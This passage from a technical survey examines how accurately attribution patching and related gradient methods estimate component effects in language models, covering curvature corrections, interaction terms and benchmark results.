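When the starting prompt has the familiar name, both methods miss the effect because the target is off. When it has the unfamiliar name, attribution patching detects the effect but slightly overstates it. It detects the effect because the second prompt supplies the change in the source and the target is on, so the target's slope isn't zero.

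The connection is missing from the graphs for both prompts because an edge appears only if its source and target are both active. Comparing the two default graphs would reveal both features, but not the inhibitory edge between them. To see that edge, the researcher would have to add the inactive target to the graph for the familiar name.

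## Interactions between components and the second-order terms

In the example with two familiar-name features, removing either inhibitor alone did nothing, but removing both would switch the "can't answer" feature on. Estimates made one component at a time have no place for joint effects like this. A second-order expansion does. If an experimenter changes several components together, with patch δ_i for component i, the change in the metric M is approximately

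ΔM ≈ Σ_i ∇_iM·δ_i + ½ Σ_i δ_iᵀH_iiδ_i + Σ_{i<j} δ_iᵀH_ijδ_j

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The ∇_iM terms are the ordinary attribution patching estimates. The H_ii terms are each component's own curvature, meaning how the slope of M with respect to that component changes as the component changes. The H_ij terms are cross terms, one for each pair of components, and they matter only when at least two components change.

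A product a·b is linear in each factor, so its only second-order term is the cross term δ_aδ_b. In the earlier product example, this term is 1 × 2 = 2, which equals the error of the tangent estimate.

| Method | First-order terms | Own curvature | Cross terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, attribution patching | kept | dropped | dropped |
| Attribution graph | partly kept | dropped | dropped |
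| Activation patching, one component at a time | kept | kept, with all higher orders | dropped |
| Integrated gradients, all inputs moving | kept | kept | kept, shared between the components |

An attribution graph keeps only part of the first-order terms because it freezes attention patterns and normalization denominators.

The same interaction can count as a component's own curvature or as a cross term, depending on which components feed it. If one early head feeds both the query and the key of a later head, the query-key product adds to the early head's own curvature. If one early head feeds the query and another feeds the key, the product is a cross term between the two early heads.

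In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of term for the heads of Qwen3-8B on the indirect-object task. For each head, they divided the square root of the sum of its squared cross terms by its own curvature. The median ratio was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77.2 among all 1,152. Much of the increase comes from each head having more cross terms. Dividing the ratios by the square root of the number of other heads suggests that a typical cross term is about as large as a head's own curvature among the 32 heads and about twice as large among all 1,152. Cross terms with opposite signs can cancel, so these ratios don't give the error for any particular joint patch.

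### Products counted twice

Edin and colleagues illustrate the problem with an input X = 3 that feeds a query with weight 4 and a key with weight 5. The query is 12 and the key is 15, so their product is 180, and setting X to zero would reduce it by 180. By the product rule, the gradient is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives an estimate of 360, twice the true change.

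Removing the query while the key stays at 15 would remove the whole 180, and so would removing the key while the query stays at 12. The gradient adds these two effects, so it counts the 180 twice. Edin and colleagues correct this by dividing the gradient by two wherever a transformer multiplies two quantities that depend on the input: query and key, attention weight and value, and the two branches of a gated MLP.

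Halving is exact for deleting X, but not for other changes. The product here is 20X², so its own curvature is easy to add as well:

| Change in X | True change | Gradient | Halved gradient | Gradient plus own curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 0 | −180 | −360 | −180 | −180 |
| 3 → 2 | −100 | −120 | −60 | −100 |
| 3 → 4 | +140 | +120 | +60 | +140 |

For the two smaller changes, the ordinary gradient is much closer than the halved one. This matters for attribution patching, where the two prompts are usually similar. Halving also fails when a component feeds only one factor. Removing just the query changes the product by −180. The ordinary gradient predicts this exactly, while the halved gradient predicts −90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by two is too coarse for components that contribute more to one factor than to the other.

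The division still helped a lot in their tests on input words. When they dropped it from their full method, removing the top-ranked words had a smaller measured effect in all 30 combinations of five models and six datasets. For Gemma-2 2B on one question-answering dataset, the effect fell from 0.59 to 0.09. These attributions compared each word with a blank space, which is closer to deleting the word than to swapping one name for another.

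An attribution graph holds attention weights constant, so it doesn't double count the product of an attention weight and a value. But it also holds both the query and the key constant, so it would give X a score of 0 for their product.

### When every separate effect is zero

Edin and colleagues borrow an example from Judea Pearl in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would kill him. The prisoner still dies if either soldier is stopped, which wrongly suggests that neither is responsible.

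This is an OR gate, which can be written as M = a + b − ab. With a = 1 and b = 1, M is 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves M at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. The slopes with respect to a and b are 1 − b and 1 − a, which are both 0 here. M also has no curvature in either input alone, so the entire effect of setting both to 0 comes from the cross term, −δ_aδ_b = −1.

Attribution patching therefore misses both inputs, but so does exact activation patching on one component at a time, because each separate effect is zero. Attention heads that read the same information from several positions can behave like this, as in the self-repair cases described earlier.

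Integrated gradients with both inputs moving together gives each a score of −½, and these add up to the correct total. But if single-component patching is the reference, both scores are false positives. Starting with a and b both at 0 also shows that both inputs matter, because restoring either one raises M to 1. The two separate effects then add up to 2 instead of 1.

Another option is to patch random subsets of components. Kramár and colleagues estimate a component's effect by comparing the average result when a subset includes it with the average when it doesn't. They show that if each component enters a subset with probability p and all interactions are between pairs, the expected estimate is the component's separate effect plus p times the sum of its cross terms. For the OR gate with p = 0.1, the expected estimate is −0.1 for each input. Kramár and colleagues treat the contribution from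 the cross terms as a bias because they want to estimate the effect of patching a component alone, but for the OR gate this contribution is the only evidence that the inputs matter.

### Paths that cancel

Attribution patching can also miss a component that has a real effect on its own. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 10 through its direct path to the output and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a total effect of +1. If the gradient overstates this decrease by only 11%, the estimated total is about 0 and the neuron appears to have no effect.

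Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, a form of dropout on the backward pass. They set the gradient through one layer's output to zero, which is equivalent to holding that output at its original value, and recalculate the estimate for every component. They repeat this for each of the model's L layers and combine the absolute values:

score = 1/(L − 1) · Σ_ℓ |estimate without layer ℓ|

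The divisor is L − 1 because dropping a component's own layer removes its direct effect. The procedure needs L extra backward passes, or about half as many if it reuses intermediate results. The improved method, AtP*, combines this procedure with recomputing the attention softmax.

In the example, dropping the later layer leaves the direct effect of 10, while dropping any other layer leaves an estimate of about 0. The score is 10/11, or 0.91, in a 12-layer model and 10/35, or 0.29, in a 36-layer model. The neuron is no longer hidden, but its score depends on the model's depth and doesn't show whether the effect is positive or negative. GradDrop is therefore more useful for deciding what to patch than for estimating the size of an effect.

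On the Barcelona prompt in Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three neurons that were among the worst false negatives. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect, which fits well with cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. Cancellation tends to depend on the pair of prompts, and Kramár and colleagues found that GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many pairs.

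Attribution graphs are less vulnerable to this kind of false negative, because their influence scores ignore the signs of paths.

### Adding a component's own curvature

Zhang and Wang correct attribution patching by adding the own-curvature term for the component they patch:

corrected estimate = ∇M·δ + ½δᵀHδ

Calculating the curvature term requires only the Hessian's product with the patch, δ, not the whole Hessian. One backward pass gives the gradient, whose dot product with δ is a single number. Differentiating that number in a second backward pass gives the Hessian-vector product, Hδ, and the dot product of Hδ with δ gives the curvature term.

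Adding the second-order term leaves a third-order error, which grows with the cube of the patch's length, so the correction can make estimates for large patches worse. For example, moving the input of a sigmoid from 2 to −4 changes its output by −0.86. The first-order estimate is −0.63, but adding the second-order term gives −2.07.

The multi-step version splits the patch into K equal steps and measures the slope and curvature again at the start of each:

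Σ_k [∇M(a_k)·δ/K + δᵀH(a_k)δ/(2K²)]

where a_k is the activation at the start of step k. Five steps give −0.88 for the sigmoid. In theory, the bound on the remaining error falls with the square of K.

The table shows results for attention heads. Errors are averaged over the five heads with the largest reference effects and given as a percentage of the range of reference effects. The integrated-gradients column gives results from moving one head at a time.

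| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too slow to run |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

One step reduced the error on 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. The exception was Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, where the error rose from 22% to 47%. Zhang and Wang attribute the increase to patches too large for a second-order approximation. Using three or more steps fixed the overshoot.

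The errors in the last two rows seem to have another cause as well, though. With enough steps, both methods should converge to the reference effect, but integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% on Pythia-410M with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. Curvature is unlikely to cause an error that doesn't shrink with more steps. The reference experiment may differ in some detail from the calculation along the path. If so, linearization isn't responsible for all of attribution patching's error on these tasks either.

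The correction also helps little when saturation is severe. At x = 8, the sigmoid's curvature is as close to zero as its slope. For the move from 8 to 0, the corrected estimate is −0.013, which is better than the tangent's −0.003 but still far from the true change of −0.5.

### What the correction costs

Zhang and Wang report that the correction takes about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching on Pythia-410M, 2.2 seconds per prompt instead of 0.8. They describe a single Hessian-vector product that covers all components at once, from which they read off each component's correction. But the entry for component i in that product is

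δ_iᵀ Σ_j H_ijδ_j

This includes the component's cross terms with all other components. For the OR gate, it would give each input a correction of −½, although each input's own curvature is zero. Isolating the own-curvature term requires a separate product for each component, which is much slower.

Zhang and colleagues timed this kind of selective correction on MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B. On factual prompts, correcting 256 of a layer's 14,336 neurons took 18.7 seconds and lowered the error only from 1.83% to 1.76%. Running exact activation patching for 1.3 seconds instead lowered it to 1.73%, and patching every neuron in the layer took 53 seconds. The correction is more worthwhile when there are few components to check and each exact patch takes a lot of compute.

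### Flagging unreliable estimates

The curvature term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as its size relative to the ordinary estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M·δ|)

Despite the name, a higher score means a less reliable estimate. When the score is near 1, the omitted curvature is about as large as the estimate. The score is 4 for the saturated sigmoid at x = 8, so it correctly identifies that estimate as unreliable, even though the correction can't fix it.

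They tested how well the score detects bad estimates, meaning those with relative errors above 50%, on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. Its AUC was 0.70, so a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time. A cutoff of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates, including 89% of the bad ones, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. These rates imply that about 16% of all the estimates were bad, compared with about 3% of those below the cutoff. The score is therefore useful for narrowing the search for bad estimates.

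Correcting only flagged components saves compute. On GPT-2 small, a cutoff of 0.1 gave 97% of the full correction's improvement with 28% of the compute. A cutoff of 0.3 saves more but can leave most of the error uncorrected. On another set of estimates from Pythia-410M, the 0.3 cutoff flagged 7% of components, and correcting those reduced the median error by 10%.

The reliability score can find heads whose effects attribution patching underestimates, such as head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, which helps detect repeated names in the indirect-object task. The head has the seventh-largest reference effect, 0.765, but attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. Its reliability score is 1.32. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404, still only about half the reference effect, but this moves the head to 12th, high enough to include it in a circuit of 20.

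### Local or downstream curvature

The chain rule helps to test Zhang and Wang's claim that most of attribution patching's error arises downstream of the patched component. For an MLP neuron with pre-activation z and activation function f, it separates two sources of curvature:

d²M/dz² = m″·f′(z)² + m′·f″(z)

where m′ and m″ are the slope and curvature of M with respect to the neuron's output. The term with m″ comes from later layers, and the term with f″ comes from the activation function.

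Part of their evidence is that the total curvature differs from f″ by a factor of 2 to 66 and is almost uncorrelated with it (0.04). But f″ affects M only after it is multiplied by m′, which varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron. The correlation could therefore be close to zero even if m″ were zero everywhere and all the curvature were local.

Patching a neuron after its activation function is a better test because it removes the f″ term and leaves the later layers unchanged. This nearly removes the error, as the previous section described. Kramár and colleagues patch neurons at this point because it makes the metric more linear in the patched activation.

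The correction's results also point to the activation function. One step reduced the error by 67% in Pythia-410M and 56% in Pythia-2.8B for neurons patched before activation, but by only 7% and 2% for neurons patched after activation. If downstream curvature caused most of the error, correcting it should have helped in both cases, because both patches pass through the same later layers.

The downstream explanation does hold for attention heads, where one step reduced the median error by 72% to 90%. But "downstream" includes the activation functions of every later MLP, so the explanation is mainly about where the nonlinearity is rather than what kind it is.

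### Scores on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests whether attribution scores can pick out a good circuit. It builds circuits of many sizes from the highest-scoring edges and measures the faithfulness of each, which is again 1 for the full model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) defines two summary scores. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a fraction k of the edges, they are

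CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk  
CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that behave like the full model, including its mistakes. The two metrics can conflict when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. For example, if every circuit preferred the right answer twice as strongly as the full model, CPR would be 2, which is excellent, but CMD would be 1, which is very bad.

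The table gives CPR followed by CMD, except in the last column, which has only CPR. That column comes from Edin and colleagues, and the others come from Zhang and Wang. Both groups used the benchmark's public test set, and their scores for the plain and path-integrated methods are mostly close.

| Model and task | Plain gradient | Path-integrated | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Interaction-aware |
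|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 1.19 / 0.035 | 1.83 / 0.032 | 2.11 / 0.025 | 2.24 / 0.025 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 0.27 / 0.041 | 1.64 / 0.019 | 1.57 / 0.018 | 1.76 / 0.018 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 / 0.086 | 1.15 / 0.070 | 0.95 / 0.060 | 1.33 / 0.027 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 1.28 / 0.045 | 3.29 / 0.054 | 1.35 / 0.051 | 2.15 / 0.054 | 3.54 |
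| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 / 0.071 | 1.58 / 0.078 | 1.80 / 0.092 | 1.97 / 0.051 | 2.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B, easy science questions | 1.43 / 0.037 | 1.60 / 0.043 | 1.76 / 0.024 | 1.94 / 0.017 | 2.36 |

The five-step correction beat the plain and path-integrated methods on both CPR and CMD in five of the six settings. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on the indirect-object task, where path integration had a much higher CPR and the plain gradient had the lowest CMD.

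The interaction-aware method of Edin and colleagues, which adjusts the softmax, freezes normalization and halves products, had the highest CPR or tied for it in every row. Its average over all 11 settings was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for path-integrated gradients and 0.93 for plain gradients. On CMD it did about as well as path integration. The benchmark selects circuits by signed scores for CPR and by absolute values for CMD. Edin and colleagues suggest that their method has an advantage only on CPR because it is good at distinguishing helpful from harmful edges, which matters only when the scores keep their signs.

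Distances can be much larger for circuits made of whole components instead of edges. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that a path-integrated baseline for components on Llama 3.1 has a CMD of 0.18 on arithmetic and 0.67 on science questions.

### Accurate scores and good circuits

The interaction-aware method has the best CPR, even though its estimates for individual heads were mostly worse than plain attribution patching's in Zhang and Wang's tests. Exact measurements don't guarantee a high CPR either. Edin and colleagues compare scores for circuits built from exact activation patching on one edge at a time:

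| Model and task | Exact patching of single edges | Plain gradient | Interaction-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 2.30 | 1.20 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 1.21 | 0.26 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 0.85 | 2.47 |

On the multiple-choice task, measuring every edge exactly gave no better circuits than one backward pass.

The main reason is that the benchmark patches all the excluded edges at once, so their cross terms affect the result. Exact single-edge scores contain no cross terms. In the OR gate, patching either input alone has no effect, so an exact ranking would exclude both and the circuit would lose the whole output. An inaccurate method that gives each input half the credit would keep at least one, which is enough to preserve the output. The edges of GPT-2 small form about 528 million pairs, so even weak interactions could add up.

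Small improvements in accuracy may also leave the circuit unchanged, because correcting an edge's score matters only if it moves the edge across the cutoff. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the one-step correction barely changed the ranking of heads. The rank correlation with the reference was 0.567 with the correction and 0.568 without it. The correction helped there because of a few heads near the cutoff.

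Edge pruning trains a mask over the edges to find a set that works well together, without scoring each edge separately. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) combined it with three gradient methods and got the best CPR and CMD on the benchmark's leaderboard at the time. In the later comparison by Edin and colleagues, that combination had a CPR of 2.23, 1.88 and 1.22 on the three tasks in the last table. It nearly matched their method on the first two but had only half its score on multiple choice, so including interactions during the search doesn't guarantee the best circuit either.

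## Measured errors of attribution patching

Attribution patching can find good circuits even when its individual scores are inaccurate. In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching with activation patching on single edges of a small model that completes Python docstrings. The two methods' scores correlated weakly across edges, with an R² of 0.27 on a logit-difference metric. The model has four attention layers and no MLPs, so activation functions can't explain the errors.

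The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. Syed and colleagues took this to mean that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are, but the slope alone doesn't show that. In ordinary linear regression, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation is √0.27, or 0.52, so the ratio is about 1.02. The estimates and the exact effects were therefore about equally spread out, and the slope is low because the correlation is weak.

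The evidence of overestimation is better for a few outlying edges. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation of one of these edges from its clean to its corrupted value, the metric rose steeply at first and then levelled off. The starting slope therefore overestimated the change.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the two methods (r = 0.089) in π0.5, a model that controls robots. For "directional" perturbations, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any perturbation type, but the measured effect was negative. For the other types, it was reasonably accurate in early layers but increasingly underestimated the effects in later ones. This pattern doesn't necessarily hold in language models. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature changed much less along the patch in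 later layers, where less computation remains before the output.

### Errors by type of component

The size of the error depends on which component the researcher patches. Zhang and Wang tested several components on prompts that ask for a fact, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. They made each contrasting prompt by replacing one token with a random one, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer. The table shows the median error relative to the effect.

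| Component | Model | Median error | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 20,993 |
| Attention head | GPT-2 small | 5.1% | 5,760 |
| Attention head | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 11,680 |
| Attention head | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 19,749 |
| Whole residual stream | GPT-2 small | 42.1% | 240 |
| Whole residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 480 |
| Whole MLP output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 980 |

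Single MLP neurons can be near either end of this range, depending on whether the patch comes before or after the activation function.

Patch size probably explains much of the difference in error between heads and whole streams. Suppose the metric is s², where s is the sum of 100 features, and a patch to all of them moves s from 1 to 2. The metric rises by 3, but the tangent estimate is 2, an error of 33%. Patching one feature moves s from 1 to 1.01. The metric rises by 0.0201 and the estimate is 0.02, an error of 0.5%.

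The estimates for the 100 features add up to 2, the same as the estimate for the whole patch. The features' separate true effects add up to 2.01, and the remaining 0.99 of the whole patch's true effect comes from interactions between features. The error from these interactions appears when an experimenter patches the whole stream, but not when they patch the features one at a time.

Results for sparse features of the residual stream fit this explanation. Zhang and Wang used sparse autoencoders to split the residual stream of GPT-2 small into features at layers 5 and 9 and found about 2,500 features per layer with a measurable effect on the indirect-object task. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.9999 at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9.

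A correlation can be this high even if the estimates are wrong. If every estimate were half the true effect, the correlation would be 1. A few features with large effects can also dominate the correlation. The average absolute errors were small too, at 0.00005 and 0.0007, but features with almost no effect lower these averages. The result is encouraging for ranking features by their individual effects, but it doesn't show that attribution patching can predict the effect of changing many features together.

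### Errors on the five most important heads

Most heads have little effect on any given prompt, so a median mainly describes heads that nobody would include in an explanation. Zhang and Wang therefore also report the average error on the five heads with the largest reference effects, as a percentage of the range of reference effects:

| Model | Indirect object | Greater-than | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
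| GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 44.1% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | – | 41.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 7.4% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8% |

The 7.4% for Gemma-2-2B may not be comparable with the rest of its column, because the greater-than task is designed for models that encode a two-digit number as one token, and Gemma splits it into more than one.

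These errors are much larger than the medians, although dividing by the range makes them look smaller. For example, if the effects range from 0 to 1 and the estimate for a head with an effect of 0.5 is 0.25, the error is 50% of the head's effect but only 25% of the range.

Attribution patching also often ranks the wrong heads highest on factual prompts. In the three models where this was measured, its top five heads included, on average, only 31% to 47% of the true top five. On the indirect-object task, it found 78% to 88% of the true top five in four models.

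Which method has the lower error can depend on whether the comparison uses the median head error or the error on the five most important heads. On factual prompts in Pythia-410M, the interaction-aware method of Edin and colleagues reduced the median head error from 4.4% to 2.6% but increased the error on the five most important heads from 68.7% to 75.1%.

### The contrasting prompt and the metric

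For the attention heads of Gemma-2-2B, the median error was 7.4% when the contrasting prompt had one random token, 16.1% when the replacement activations came from an unrelated prompt, and 18.3% when they were zeros. One random token may leave many heads almost unchanged, whereas zeros delete the whole output of every head.

However, patching with zeros isn't always the worst choice. On the indirect-object task, it gave a larger error than patching with activations from another prompt in GPT-2 small (13.2% compared with 4.9%), but a smaller one in Pythia-410M (9.4% compared with 13.3%).

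The output metric can also cause errors. Suppose only two answers are possible and the correct one has a logit 4 higher than the other. Its log-probability is −0.02. If a patch lowers the logit difference by 8, to −4, the log-probability falls to −4.02. The slope at the start is only 0.018, so the tangent estimate is a fall of 0.14 instead of 4. For the reverse patch, which raises the logit difference from −4 to 4, the estimate is a rise of 7.9, nearly twice the true rise. Using the logit difference as the metric would avoid this error, because it is linear in the logits.

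Together, these choices can change the measured error. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and Wang found an error of 60.8% for the five most important heads, using a random token in the contrasting prompt and a log-probability metric. On factual prompts in the same model, Zhang and colleagues, in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found an error of 1.8% for all the MLP neurons in a layer, using a logit-difference metric. The 1.8% is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects. Neither percentage describes the accuracy of attribution patching on Gemma-2-9B in general.

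### Head 11 in layer 4

Attribution patching can produce a mostly correct ranking and still miss an important head. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, it places head 11 of layer 4 27th instead of 7th. The head's reference effect is 0.77 in log-probability, which changes the probability of the correct name by a factor of about 2.1. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.17, a factor of about 1.2.

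The rest of the ranking is surprisingly good. Attribution patching's top 15 contains 93% of the true top 15, its top 20 contains 95% of the true top 20, and its top 26 contains 96% of the true top 26. Exactly one head is missing from each list. It must be head 11 in layer 4, because it belongs in all three lists and attribution patching ranks it below all three cutoffs. So even the list with 96% overlap omits one of the ten most important heads. This is the kind of false negative that Kramár and colleagues designed their corrections to find.

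Zhang and Wang say that attribution patching tends to underestimate the effects of heads with large activations, because swapping the names gives these heads large patches. They call this head a duplicate-token head, which detects repeated words. Wang and colleagues, who mapped the circuit, classified it as a previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one before. In their circuit, its output helps later heads detect the repeated name, and those heads influence where the Name Movers attend. Its effect therefore passes through several attention patterns, and a saturated softmax in any of them could make the slope too small.

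The curvature correction fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The estimate is too low by 0.59, and the second-order correction recovers only 0.23 of that. The other 0.36 must come from higher-order terms, which we would expect to matter if the patch were large enough to move an attention pattern out of saturation.

### Errors that repeat

Averaging over prompts doesn't remove errors like this if they recur across prompts, as Zhang and colleagues found. In a small test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and each component's error on one set of prompts was a good predictor of its error on another.

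They also tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by splitting 50 prompts into two halves and comparing each head's errors in one half with its errors in the other. The correlation was 0.57 to 0.62 for subject-verb agreement, 0.69 for the indirect-object task and about 0.8 for facts. These correlations cover only the 87 to 137 heads per setting with exact measurements in both halves. The researchers chose heads with large estimates to measure, so errors on other heads may be less consistent.

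Errors on a single prompt often share a sign. For the neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign in 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task.

The pattern is much stronger after averaging over prompts. For the Qwen heads, the sum of the errors was 81% to 96% as large as it would be if they all had the same sign. A figure of 90% means that 95% of the total error is in one direction.

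Part of a shared error could come from the reference measurements. Each exact effect is a patched score minus the same unpatched score, so a rounding error in the unpatched score would shift every effect by the same amount. This could matter when thousands of neurons have tiny effects. Zhang and colleagues checked for numerical problems by recalculating the model's final step at higher precision, which affected the results of their correction method.

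### Correcting estimates with exact measurements

If many estimates are wrong by a similar amount, measuring a few of them exactly can help to correct the rest. With a budget of 256 exact measurements for one layer on one prompt, Zhang and colleagues do this:

1. Calculate the attribution patching estimate for every neuron in the layer.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates into eight equal groups, and measure the exact effects of eight random neurons from each group.
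3. Find the median error of these 64 estimates, where the error is the exact effect minus the estimate. Add this median to the estimates for all unmeasured neurons.
4. Use the other 192 measurements to replace the largest remaining estimates with exact effects.

Using the median rather than the mean matters because a few neurons have very large errors. Suppose five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and −0.50. Correcting by the median, 0.03, would improve most of the estimates, while correcting by the mean, −0.076, would make most of them worse. In the experiments, the median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

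The sample also has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead calculated the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the shift made the results worse in eight of the nine combinations and nearly doubled the error on the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-9B.

The table shows how much the method reduced the average error compared with using the same computing time to measure exactly the effects with the largest estimates.

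| Model | Neurons per layer | Indirect object | Facts | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The largest model therefore still benefits when the researchers measure only 1% of the neurons in a layer, but its indirect-object result comes from just ten prompts.

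Rescoring the same estimates at higher precision reduced the gains for Qwen3-32B to 8% to 14%. When Zhang and colleagues also calculated the correction from the higher-precision measurements, the gains were 14% to 17%. Rounding therefore affects the results but doesn't explain most of the shared error.

These are percentage reductions in an error that was already small. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-9B, exact measurements alone lowered the error from 1.83% to 1.73%, while the full method lowered it to 1.23% in about the same time. Both ways of using the exact measurements found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the extra accuracy is more useful for estimating effects than for finding the top components.

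Whether the method saves time depends on the accuracy a researcher needs. On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-9B, the method was 7.9 times faster than exact measurement of the largest estimates at getting the error below 1%. On subject-verb agreement, exact measurement was faster because 32 measurements were enough. On facts, the method did not get the error below 1%.

The same idea can work across prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts, calculated each measured head's average error, and used it to correct that head's average effect on 100 new prompts. This correction reduced the error of average scores by 75% to 79% on facts, even though the measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads. That makes sense if a few heads cause most of the error.

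But on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction increased the error of the average scores by 52%. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the average error and is less than twice as large. This one may not meet that condition because the researchers measured each head only on prompts where its estimate was large, and its errors on those prompts may differ from its usual ones. Sampling prompts at random would avoid this bias but use more measurements on heads with little effect.

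### Integrated gradients that don't reach the exact effect

Another problem with the large errors on factual prompts is that integrated gradients for one head at a time should converge to the exact effect, but in Zhang and Wang's results they don't. If the slope changes at a steady rate along the path, using ten points should remove at least 90% of attribution patching's error. On factual prompts, it removed 7% in Pythia-410M, 22% in Gemma-2-2B and 23% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, leaving errors of 64%, 41% and 32% respectively.

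Using too few steps is an unlikely cause. The five-step curvature correction follows the same path in a different way, and its errors on these three tasks were within 0.5 percentage points of those of integrated gradients. A sharp bend between two sampled points could cause errors in either method, but probably not by the same amount in both across three models. Sampling more points also didn't help on the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M.

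The log-probability metric doesn't explain the gap. It can make attribution patching inaccurate, but because it is smooth, integrated gradients should still match the exact effect if both calculations use the same metric. Dividing the errors by the range of effects changes only their scale.

A mismatch between the path calculation and the reference experiment is still the more likely explanation. For example, they might patch in different directions. Zhang and Wang's introduction describes copying clean activations into a corrupted run, but their list of symbols defines the starting activation as the clean one. If the two directions differed, adding steps wouldn't make the results agree. The mismatch might be negligible for heads with small effects, where the model is nearly linear, and large for the most important heads. This matches the results, but it is only a hypothesis.

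Rounding explains the measured errors less well. Zhang and Wang calculate gradients in 32-bit precision and use mixed precision elsewhere, which could make the two calculations disagree slightly. But rounding should cause the largest relative errors for heads with small effects, and these heads have the smallest errors.

Zhang and Wang's published numbers for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small are also inconsistent. They report errors of 23.3% for the five-step correction and 33.0% for integrated gradients, but in the same table they give the difference as 0.16 percentage points and call the result a tie. At least one of these numbers must be wrong or come from a different calculation.

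Integrated gradients behaved as expected in later experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who used a logit difference and 32-bit reference measurements. They applied the method to 256 neurons per layer in Gemma-2-9B and left the other estimates unchanged. Four and eight integration points gave the same error to three decimal places. On factual prompts, the error was 1.757%, close to the 1.725% from making a limited number of exact measurements. The method therefore seems to work when the path and the reference match.

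To settle the question for the earlier results, a researcher could take one head with a large discrepancy, add points until the integral stops changing, and compare the integral with the change in the metric between the two ends of the same path. If these agree but the reported reference effect is different, the reference experiment used a different intervention or metric.

Until someone does this, the errors on factual prompts can't be read as the error caused by linearization. If integrated gradients has converged, the linearization error must lie between the difference and the sum of the two reported errors:

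| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients | Possible linearization error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 3.3% | 14.8% to 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8% | 3.2% | 11.6% to 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 16.5% | 6.6% | 9.9% to 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6% | 32.0% | 9.6% to 73.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 40.6% | 11.1% to 92.3% |
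| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 63.9% | 4.7% to 132.6% |

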